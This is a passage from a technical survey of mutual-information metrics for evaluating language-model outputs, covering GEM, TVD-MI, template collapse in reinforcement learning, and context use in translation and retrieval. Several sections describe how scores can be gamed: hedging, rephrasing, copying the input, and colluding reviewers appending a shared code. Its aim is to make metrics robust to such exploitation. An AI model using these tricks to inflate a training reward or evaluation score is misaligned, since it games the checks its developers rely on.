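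An estimate of MI has no such guarantee. Xu, Lu and colleagues show that if the expected score is within ε of the true MI for the original and every rewritten version, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. In the worst case, the original is scored ε too low and the rewritten version ε too high. They call the assumption strong, because rewriting can produce text unlike any text on which the estimate is accurate. The bound is also weak when ε is large. At least one of the two GEM scores given earlier for Claude 3 Opus is off by more than 17 nats. An ε of 17 would allow a gain of 34 nats, about three times the gap between the best and worst systems with the larger scoring model.

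For log-probability PMI on fixed references, the bias formula gives a tighter limit. The unconditional divergence is the same before and after rewriting, so it cancels:

gain = (change in MI) + (conditional divergence before − conditional divergence after).

Rewriting never increases mutual information, and the conditional divergence afterwards is never negative, so the score can rise by at most the conditional divergence before rewriting. Rewriting can raise the score only by putting the same information into a form from which the scoring model makes better predictions.

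A reviewer can raise the score without adding information by hedging. Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper's experiments are weak, and a second reviewer agrees 87.5% of the time. An overconfident scoring model assigns agreement a probability of 98%. The average log-probability of the second reviewer's verdict is then 0.875 log 0.98 + 0.125 log 0.02 = −0.507. If the first reviewer always writes "probably weak" instead, and the model lowers its probability of agreement to 87.5%, the average rises to −0.377. The gain of 0.130 nats equals the model's whole conditional divergence.

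The inequality covers only changes made using the candidate alone. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, point out that it fails when someone adds overlap with other responses, whether or not that overlap is useful. A reviewer can raise the true MI with other reviews by going back to the paper and listing every dataset in it. Two reviewers can also collude by ending their reviews with the same code, computed from the paper's title.

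### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo replace log-probabilities with a question. A language model reads two responses and judges whether they come from the same source. It does this for true pairs and for mismatched ones, and the score is

(share of true pairs recognised) + (share of mismatched pairs rejected) − 1.

They call the method TVD-MI, because the score is a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation distance:

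½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x) p(y)|.

In the two-input example from the first section, the best rule accepts input 1 with output a and input 2 with output b, and rejects every other pair. It accepts 70% of true pairs and rejects 60% of randomly re-paired ones, so the score is 0.3. With two equally likely inputs, the maximum score is 0.5.

TVD-MI works with any chat model because it doesn't need token probabilities. No single pair can dominate the average, the way a PMI of −2,000 caused by a formatting error can. But the score stops rising once the model can link two texts, so a review with one telltale detail can score as well as one with ten.

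Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten datasets of translations, summaries and paper reviews. They prompted GPT-4o-mini in about 30 ways per dataset, some honest (including changes of style) and some misleading or lazy. The average scores of the two groups differed by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations under TVD-MI and by 0.7 to 2.7 under PMI from log-probabilities. A GPT-4o-mini judge that didn't see the source preferred the misleading and lazy responses on three of the datasets.

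Averaging over many comparisons makes these differences look larger than they are for single pairs. Robertson and Koyejo also measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one faithful and one problematic response, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. On translations and summaries, the rate was 70% to 77% for TVD-MI and 66% to 74% for PMI. On paper reviews, it was only 54% for TVD-MI and 48% for PMI.

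TVD-MI used GPT-4o-mini and PMI used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of method may not explain the whole difference. On a set of book translations, TVD-MI's effect size fell from 3.1 to 1.9 when Llama was the judge, compared with 2.7 for PMI. The Llama run of TVD-MI covered only 30 items.

Changes to surface form hurt PMI more than TVD-MI. On summaries of Reddit posts, inserting short markers at regular intervals lowered PMI's rate from 69% to 55% and TVD-MI's from 77% to 71%. The markers were computed from the context. If two summaries of the same post received the same marker, the change increased their true MI, as the code shared by colluding reviewers does.

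With 30 systems, TVD-MI needs 870 comparisons per item. Robertson (2025) found in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that a third of the data was enough to rank them. On summaries of medical papers, this ranking had a correlation of 0.972 with the ranking from the full data. The rankings produced with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B as judges had a correlation of 0.872 with each other.

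### Tests on seven datasets

Xu, Lu and colleagues compared these methods on three datasets of reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They treat each metric as a combination of four choices: the measure of information, the way to estimate it, the unit of text and the source of the predictions. The measure is either ordinary MI (labelled KL) or the total-variation version (TV).

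Token log-probabilities give four metrics. Two of them also use a mismatched reference r⁻, taken from another task.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| KL, direct (GEM) | PMI(c; r) |
| KL, f-variational | 1 + PMI(c; r) − exp PMI(c; r⁻) |
| TV, direct | ½ \|1 − exp(−PMI(c; r))\| |
| TV, f-variational | ½ sign PMI(c; r) − ½ sign PMI(c; r⁻) |

With exact probabilities, each one averages to the MI of its kind. Their rank correlations with human ratings were very different:

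| Metric | Medical answers | News summaries | Student reviews, set 1 | Student reviews, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, direct (GEM) | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.460 | 0.475 |
| KL, f-variational | 0.051 | 0.059 | −0.218 | −0.355 |
| TV, direct | −0.025 | 0.095 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| TV, f-variational | 0.129 | 0.085 | −0.053 | −0.036 |
| TVD-MI | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.286 | 0.042 |
| Statement-level TV | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.468 |
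| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 0.315 | 0.400 | 0.462 | 0.569 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.256 | 0.477 | 0.539 | 0.631 |

The scale of the PMI estimates probably explains the failures among the first four. If a mismatched pair has an estimated PMI of 20 nats, its exponential is about 485 million, which outweighs every other term in the KL f-variational score. Detailed reviews are likely to have the highest PMI with unrelated reviews, so they get the worst scores. The TV f-variational score uses only the sign of each PMI estimate, so it is zero for most candidates if the blank prompt makes nearly every estimate positive, for matched and mismatched pairs alike. GEM avoids both problems because an error in the unconditional term shifts the scores of all candidates for the same reference equally.

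GEM came close to the judges on student reviews but agreed only weakly with ratings of summaries and medical answers.

The new statement-level metric uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each reference into separate claims and check whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of claims supported in the matched reference minus the average share supported in references from other tasks. A candidate that supports six of ten claims in the matched reference and an average of one in ten elsewhere scores 0.5. A vague candidate that supports three in ten claims in every reference scores zero.

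Xu, Lu and colleagues then altered the candidates. Their six degradations were:

- substituting a response to another task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting and refilling
- rewriting from weak context, such as an abstract
- compressing to about a tenth of the length
- reversing the verdict

The six manipulations were rephrasing the text, adding filler, and making it more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. Not every manipulation suited every dataset.

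| Metric | Degradations with no significant fall, of 37 | Manipulations with a significant rise, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level TV | 3 | 0 |
| Four language-model judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

These counts depend partly on noise. A noisy metric passes the manipulation tests more easily, because only a significant rise counts as a failure, but fails the degradation tests more easily, because passing requires a significant fall. When a model rephrased reviews from ICLR 2026, GEM rose by 0.07 standard deviations with a margin of error of 0.05, which counts as a failure. TVD-MI's margin on the same test was 0.13, so the same rise would have passed. The statement-level metric's margins were similar to GEM's, which makes its lack of failures more convincing.

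Five of GEM's seven failures were on the ICLR 2026 reviews, where all five manipulations by a language model raised its score. These included hedging and exaggeration, which are opposites. For rephrasing, Xu, Lu and colleagues suspect that reorganising a review makes it easier to match with the reference, and the same explanation would apply to the other four manipulations. It also fits the limit derived above, because clearer organisation lets the scoring model use information that was already in the review. The measured rises in GEM's score were small. Rephrasing raised the score from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge by 0.25 standard deviations, over three times the rise in GEM's score.

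All the metrics had trouble with text written from weak context. GEM didn't fall significantly on the ICLR 2026 reviews or on either set of answers. The judges often gave such text higher scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its scores by 1.18 standard deviations on the medical answers. The higher scores for answers may be correct. In a question-answering task, the weak context is the question itself, so the "degraded" text is a new answer by Claude Haiku 4.5, which could be better than the original.

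### False answers and copied inputs

A high PMI means that an output is specific to its input, and false answers can be just as specific as true ones. Suppose a museum opens at noon on Mondays and someone asks, "When do you open on Mondays?" With invented log-probabilities, three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our opening hours are online." | True, generic | −9.0 | −11.5 | 2.5 |
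| "On Mondays we open at noon." | True, specific | −8.5 | −20.5 | 12.0 |
| "On Mondays we open at ten." | False, specific | −7.6 | −20.0 | 12.4 |

The false answer scores higher because museums open at ten more often than at noon, and the scoring model has no information about this museum's hours. If the input included the timetable, log p(y|x) might rise to −5 for "noon" and fall to −15 for "ten", giving PMIs of 15.5 and 5. PMI can therefore detect some false statements when the input contains the facts, as when the input is an article and the generated text is its summary.

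Comparison with a reference has the same weakness if the reference doesn't contradict the false claim. In Robertson and Koyejo's tests on news articles, summaries with an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.623 on TVD-MI, close to the 0.636 for human summaries and far above the 0.386 for lazy ones. On paper reviews, faithful reviews scored 0.901 and those that misreported the results scored 0.893. The score can fall when references contradict a claim. Reversing a review's verdict significantly lowered GEM on all three of Xu, Lu and colleagues' review datasets.

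An easy way to get a high PMI is to copy the input, because language models predict a copied passage almost perfectly after the first few words. Suppose the tokens of a 400-token article have an average log-probability of −2.5 nats without the article in the prompt and −0.05 with it. An output that repeats the article then has a PMI of 980 nats. A good 50-token summary whose tokens average −3 nats without the article and −1 with it has a PMI of only 100 nats. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, because the copy still scores 2.45 nats per token and the summary scores 2.

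*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* lists copying the source as a weakness of several metrics, including three versions of BARTScore. GEM's rewriting step gives some protection against this, since a copied paper contains few lines of the form "The reviewer criticizes". For other tasks, an evaluator can find the passages an output shares word for word with its input and report how much of the PMI comes from them.

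### Common phrases and familiar style

Log-probability alone has other weaknesses that PMI largely avoids. *On the Blind Spots* built nonsense passages by randomly stringing together the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 large gave them an average log-probability of −1.49 nats per token, against −3.24 for real passages, a difference of about 450 nats over 256 tokens. The nonsense should have a PMI near zero with any given input, because its phrases are about as probable without the input. Repetition also raises average log-probability but adds little to PMI, because the first occurrence of a sentence makes the second one predictable with or without the input.

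The bias towards related models, described earlier for BART and T5, also appeared in GPT-2. GPT-2 small gave higher probabilities to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself than to text from fine-tuned GPT-2 large. OPT, a model from outside the GPT-2 family, gave higher probabilities to the text from fine-tuned GPT-2 large. As explained earlier, part of this bias should cancel in PMI.

Later results for GEM are mixed. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of rephrasing by Llama, with Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model. The rephrasing lowered the score when GPT-4o rewrote both texts before scoring, but raised it when Llama 3.2 did. A shared style could explain the rise, but filler raised the score too, so the cause may be that Llama 3.2 rewrote the texts less well. Using different model families for generating, rewriting and scoring avoids this ambiguity.

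### References must contain information from people

GEM can't distinguish reviews that agree because both reviewers understood the paper from reviews that agree because both reviewers asked the same chatbot. The chatbot's reviews may even agree more closely than honest ones.

Suppose raters give yes-or-no labels and both answers are equally common. Two honest raters who are each independently right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and the mutual information between their labels is 0.066 nats. If two raters copy the same chatbot, they agree on every item and the mutual information is 0.693 nats, even if the chatbot is right only 60% of the time.

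Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose conditioning mutual information on the chatbot's answer in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. In the example, this leaves the copiers with zero mutual information and the honest raters with 0.062 nats, almost as much as before. Their method gives a worker credit for agreeing with another worker on the same question and subtracts credit for agreement across different questions that the chatbot gave the same label.

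They tested the assumptions behind this method on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. After conditioning, people's labels were still more correlated with each other than the models' labels were, as long as the evaluator and the cheats used the same model. However, separate answers from one model usually remained somewhat correlated. The method should therefore catch workers who copy a chatbot or guess on some questions, but not necessarily those who blend its answers with their own.

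The equivalent for PMI is to put a chatbot's review of the same paper in both prompts, as GEM-S does with an abstract. A candidate then earns credit only for what it adds to the chatbot's review. If every reference came from that chatbot, most scores should fall towards zero, which would at least be a sign that the references contain little human judgment.

### Checks before trusting the score

An evaluator can find most of these problems by altering a sample of outputs and scoring them again.

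| Alteration | Expected result | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange outputs between inputs | A large fall | Look for errors in the code or prompts |
| Delete every other sentence | A fall | Use a larger scoring model or more outputs |
| Rephrase every output and add filler | No rise | Rewrite all outputs in one style before scoring |
| Substitute text written from the topic alone | A fall | Put the topic in both prompts |
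| Change one important fact | A fall | Check facts separately |
| Substitute a copy of the input | No rise | Exclude copied passages |

Testing all six rows on 200 outputs takes about 2,400 runs of the scoring model, two per altered output. The size of each change matters more than its statistical significance. If rephrasing adds 1.5 nats and two systems are 1 nat apart, the difference in score may come from phrasing alone.

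People should also rate 100 to 200 of the outputs. The evaluator can then compare how well the score, a word count and a language-model judge each correlate with those ratings. This can show that a score is worse than useless, as the KL f-variational score was for the student reviews.

Testing the score on a fixed list of alterations isn't enough if it will serve as a training reward or select the best of many outputs, because optimisation can find weaknesses the list doesn't cover. Xu, Lu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. A simple version is to generate 50 outputs for each input and ask people to compare the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. If they don't prefer the highest-scoring output, the score isn't safe to optimise.

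## Testing whether a model uses its input

Even when PMI is too noisy to grade a single review, it can still show whether a model's outputs depend on its inputs at all. For this purpose, the outputs only have to be more probable after their own inputs than after others; they don't have to be good.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues use the score this way to monitor language models during reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more probable. Most of the tasks take several turns. At each turn, the model reads the current state, such as the state of a puzzle, then writes a reasoning trace and chooses an action.

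### Varied reasoning that ignores the prompt

Researchers often track entropy during such training to check that the reasoning stays varied. With X for the prompt and Z for the trace, the quantity they track is H(Z|X), the entropy of the traces that the model writes for the same prompt. It is only one part of the total variety:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X),

where I(X; Z) is the MI between prompts and traces. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and the model has two equally probable traces for each, making four in all. H(Z|X) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, and so is the MI. If training then leads the model to use all four traces equally often after either prompt, H(Z|X) doubles to 1.386 nats and the MI falls to zero. Someone who tracked only entropy would think the reasoning had become richer.

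Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for traces that differ from one attempt to the next but would each suit any prompt. Low entropy, by contrast, can be harmless. A model that always writes the same good trace for a given prompt, and a different one for every other prompt, has an H(Z|X) of zero and the highest possible MI.

Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of the traces comes from a source that ignores the prompt, the MI is at most (1 − α) times its original value. In the two-input system from the first section, replacing half of the outputs with the generic reply g halves the MI, from 0.253 nats to 0.127.

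Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. The reward then gives no basis for favouring one attempt over another, but two other terms in the training objective still change the model. One penalises the model for moving away from its starting point and the other rewards entropy, and neither depends on whether a trace suits its prompt. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the part of the update that came from the task grew with the variance, while the part from the other two terms stayed about the same.

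Their remedy is to train only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this raised the peak success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average gain over four tasks was 6.9 points.

### Scoring every trace after every prompt

Wang and colleagues measure how much traces depend on their prompts. They take a training batch of P prompts with G traces each and compute the log-probability of every trace after every prompt. The simplest measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of traces that are more probable after their own prompt than after any other in the batch. If the traces do not depend on their prompts, this accuracy is about 1/P. That is 12.5% for the main experiments, which use 8 prompts per batch, and 1.56% for a batch of 64.

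A second measure is the batch estimate of PMI described earlier. It has a matched term, computed with the trace's own prompt, and a batch-average term, computed over all P prompts. The table gives invented log-probabilities for three prompts with one trace each.

| Model | Trace written for | After prompt 1 | After prompt 2 | After prompt 3 | Batch average | Matched minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
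| Healthy | Prompt 1 | −100.0 | −130.0 | −125.0 | −101.10 | 1.10 |
| Healthy | Prompt 2 | −128.0 | −104.0 | −135.0 | −105.10 | 1.10 |
| Healthy | Prompt 3 | −122.0 | −131.0 | −98.0 | −99.10 | 1.10 |
| Collapsed | Prompt 1 | −100.0 | −100.2 | −99.9 | −100.03 | 0.03 |
| Collapsed | Prompt 2 | −104.1 | −104.0 | −104.3 | −104.13 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed | Prompt 3 | −97.9 | −97.7 | −98.0 | −97.86 | −0.14 |

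The healthy model has a retrieval accuracy of 100%, and all its traces score log 3, the maximum for a batch of three. In the collapsed model, only the trace for prompt 2 is most probable after its own prompt, so the accuracy is one in three, which is the chance level, and the mean difference is 0.003 nats. The usual entropy estimate, the negative of the average matched term, does not distinguish the models, because their matched terms are the same and it is 100.7 nats for both.

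Wang and colleagues also use a standardized score. They divide both terms by the number of tokens, average the differences, and divide the result by the standard deviation of the batch-average terms plus 0.001. If every trace in the example has 100 tokens, the healthy model scores 0.42 and the collapsed one 0.001. The denominator measures how much the traces differ in overall probability, not how much they depend on the prompt. Halving that spread would raise the healthy model's score to 0.82 without changing its PMI. One version smooths out sudden jumps by using a running standard deviation that combines 90% of the previous value with 10% of the current batch's. A gradual change in the spread would still alter the score, so the unstandardized difference is worth plotting too.

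Retrieval accuracy is easier to interpret because its chance level is known, but it doesn't measure how much more probable a trace is after its own prompt. A trace that copies the puzzle and continues with boilerplate would be matched correctly every time. In later turns, the prompt also includes the model's own earlier reasoning, so a trace may match it just by reusing its wording. Scoring only the first turn, as some of Wang and colleagues' variants do, avoids this second problem.

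Reasoning traces also became shorter during training in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues tracked their length, and shortening a trace tends by itself to raise its per-token score.

With 8 prompts and 16 traces each, the method needs 1,024 log-probabilities, one for each trace after each prompt. Training already uses the 128 for traces after their own prompts, but the other 896 are extra, although Wang and colleagues write that the method takes no extra inference pass.

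### How well the scores track success

When Wang and colleagues trained without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy rose. This is the best evidence that the measure could serve as an early warning. But it comes from training curves, not from a count of how often such a fall preceded a failure, so practitioners can't use it to decide how large a fall should stop a run.

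A standardized score that covers all turns had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success across runs with different amounts of filtering, entropy bonus and penalty for moving away from the starting model. Entropy's correlations with task success were between −0.11 and −0.14.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variance in the ranks. If it came from 20 runs, its 95% interval would be about −0.06 to 0.71, and the entropy figures would be indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations this small are weak evidence for that. Filtering may also improve success and dependence on the prompt separately, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

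Their comparison of filtering methods on Sokoban includes some clear exceptions:

| Prompts used for training | Retrieval accuracy | Peak success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Those making up 90% of the total reward variance | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Chosen by trace length | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The set-up with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest success, and the one with the lowest accuracy had the highest success. Across all 12 distinct set-ups compared, the rank correlation between accuracy and success is −0.16. Twelve set-ups are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.39, and the accuracies come from the step where success peaked, which may be before any collapse. Still, retrieval accuracy would have been a poor way to choose between these methods.

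In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, their MI measure was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, and success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. This is good evidence that reward variance affects both, but it doesn't show that the loss of dependence on the input caused the failures.

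The study covers seven tasks, including navigation, arithmetic, web shopping and programming. Most runs used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the others used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, a small Llama 3.2 and a small vision-language model. The results may not hold for the far larger models now in use.

### Translation models and the preceding sentences

The same question came up earlier in machine translation. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" should be "sie", because the German word for church is feminine. A model that translates only the second sentence has no way to determine the pronoun's gender. Many systems therefore take the preceding sentences as context, but they may not use them.

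Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, proposed conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) to measure how much a model uses them. For a source sentence x, a human translation y and context c, it is the average over a test set of

log p(y|x, c) − log p(y|x).

This measure is a mean conditional PMI. Both runs include the source sentence, just as both runs in GEM-S include the synopsis. Fernandes and colleagues train one model with varying amounts of context and use it to compute both terms, because with two separate models the difference could come from their training instead of the context.

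The experiments covered translation of TED talks from English into German and French. For models trained only on the talks, the first context sentence raised the score most, and further sentences added little or even reduced it. Previous sentences of the translation helped slightly more than previous sentences of the source. A larger model, pretrained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, made even more use of the previous translated sentences but hardly used the source ones.

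Fernandes and colleagues checked CXMI using pairs of correct and incorrect translations. For each pair, they recorded whether the model gave the correct translation a higher probability only when it had the context. The correlation between this result and CXMI was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice. Some correlation was likely anyway, because both measures depend on the same log-probabilities.

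They then tried to increase the use of context by hiding random words of the current source sentence during training, and CXMI rose. In a model that received one previous sentence in each language, hiding 10% of the words raised accuracy on German pronouns from 61.1% to 66.0%. BLEU also rose, from 26.85 to 27.72, but it rose by about as much in a model with no context, from 26.36 to 27.26. The gain in general quality therefore can't be credited to better use of context.

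*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the score to single sentences and words. It takes the highest-scoring words in translations from English into 14 languages and sorts them by why context helped. Besides pronouns, it identifies levels of formality, consistent word choice, verb forms and words that English leaves out. A PMI table by token is useful here because it shows where context matters without a list of cases prepared in advance. The context-aware models tested in the paper were only marginally better than models without context.

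A CXMI near zero is ambiguous, since the model may ignore the context or the context may rarely matter. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, separate these explanations by replacing the context with random words. They compared three English-to-German models:

| Model | CXMI, correct context | CXMI, random words | BLEU, correct context | BLEU, random words | Pronoun accuracy with context |
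|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads context and sentence as one text | +0.014 | −0.320 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 58% |
| Processes context separately | −0.002 | −0.002 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 43% |
| Trained on single sentences only | −2.100 | −2.980 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 47% |

The model that processes context separately has the best BLEU but evidently doesn't use the context, since giving it random words as context makes no difference. The model that processes everything as one text responds to context. Its CXMI is small partly because context seldom matters in these talks, where only 0.4% of the words are pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence. On a test set of such pronouns, its accuracy rose from 45% without context to 58% with it.

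Random words are a crude control, because any model trained on normal text may do badly after nonsense. Sentences from another talk would better test whether the model uses what the context is about.

### Ordering retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation finds documents related to a question and puts them in the prompt. The order of the documents affects the answer, and models tend to do best when the useful document is first or last. In *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) choose an order without knowing the answer. They score each order by the PMI between the question q and the documents d. Since log p(q) is the same for every order, log p(q|d) is enough to rank them. The averages they report as PMI are all negative, although documents about a question's topic should make the question more probable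 and the PMI positive. The reported values are probably log p(q|d) without log p(q) subtracted, which would affect only comparisons between questions.

Their main test used 2,655 factual questions from NQ-Open, with 10, 20 or 30 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They moved this document through the list and compared accuracy for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring orders. The highest-scoring order gave higher accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and number of documents. With 20 documents, the difference was 5.1 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.2 points for the MPT model.

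Results were weaker on ELI5, a set of questions that need longer explanations. The highest-scoring order did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, usually by less than a point. One of these results appears to be printed twice.

Liu and colleagues then used the score to choose the order. One method tries each rotation of the list and keeps the one with the highest score. Another estimates which document is most useful, from the scores when each document is at either end of the list, and puts that document first. They tested both on 500 NQ-Open questions with 20 documents each:

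| Model | Average of random orders | Best-scoring rotation | Most useful document first, by estimate | Document with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat-tuned | 62.9% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 47.7% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 61.5% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 66.4% |

The gains are useful but well short of what a perfect choice would achieve, especially for the base model. On ELI5, the best-scoring rotation gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points. The methods add only 0.8 and 2 seconds to a response that takes about 10 seconds, because the model only has to process the prompt again, not generate another answer.

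Liu and colleagues offer a derivation in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the PMI plus a constant. The "constant" depends on the documents and their order, so the result doesn't show that a better-scoring order gives better answers. It also relies on two assumptions that conflict. One is that knowing the model will answer correctly doesn't change p(q|d). The other is that, if it will answer incorrectly, the question's probability is p(q), as if there were no documents. Let w be the probability of a correct answer given only the documents. Then

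p(q|d) = w p(q|d) + (1 − w) p(q),

which is possible only if w is 1 or p(q|d) equals p(q). In the second case the PMI is always zero. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

### Dependence without correct use

A model can depend strongly on its input and still use it wrongly. The faulty two-input system that swaps its usual answers has the same mutual information as the correct system (0.253 nats) and the same retrieval accuracy (80%, counting a tie as half). No measure that uses only the system's own probabilities can distinguish the two.

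Mohammed and Niculae used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input word contributes to an output word, to see what their translation models relied on when translating ambiguous pronouns. In the model trained only on single sentences, 89.7% of the contribution came from the context but only 1.7% came from the words the pronouns referred to, and the translations were almost useless, with a BLEU of 3.5. In the model that read everything as one text, the context contributed less overall (78.1%), but the words the pronouns referred to contributed more (2.9%).

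Context can also change outputs without improving them. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translations with and without context differ substantially and systematically but are often similar in overall quality.

Retrieved documents carry a similar risk. A museum's timetable from last year makes a question about its opening hours more probable, just as the current one does, so both would have high PMI with the question. But the old timetable could lead the model to a wrong answer.

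Testing for correct use requires inputs where the evaluator knows how the answer should change. For example, the evaluator could give the model a timetable that lists opening at noon, then the same timetable with the opening time changed to ten, and score "noon" after each. A model that uses the opening time might give log-probabilities of −0.3 and −5.0, a difference of 4.7 nats. A model that has only learned that timetables precede questions about times might give −1.5 after both timetables and −3.0 after a blank prompt. Its PMI against the blank prompt would be 1.5 nats, but the difference between the two timetables would be zero. A negative difference would mean the model responds to the opening time in the wrong direction, as the system with swapped answers does.
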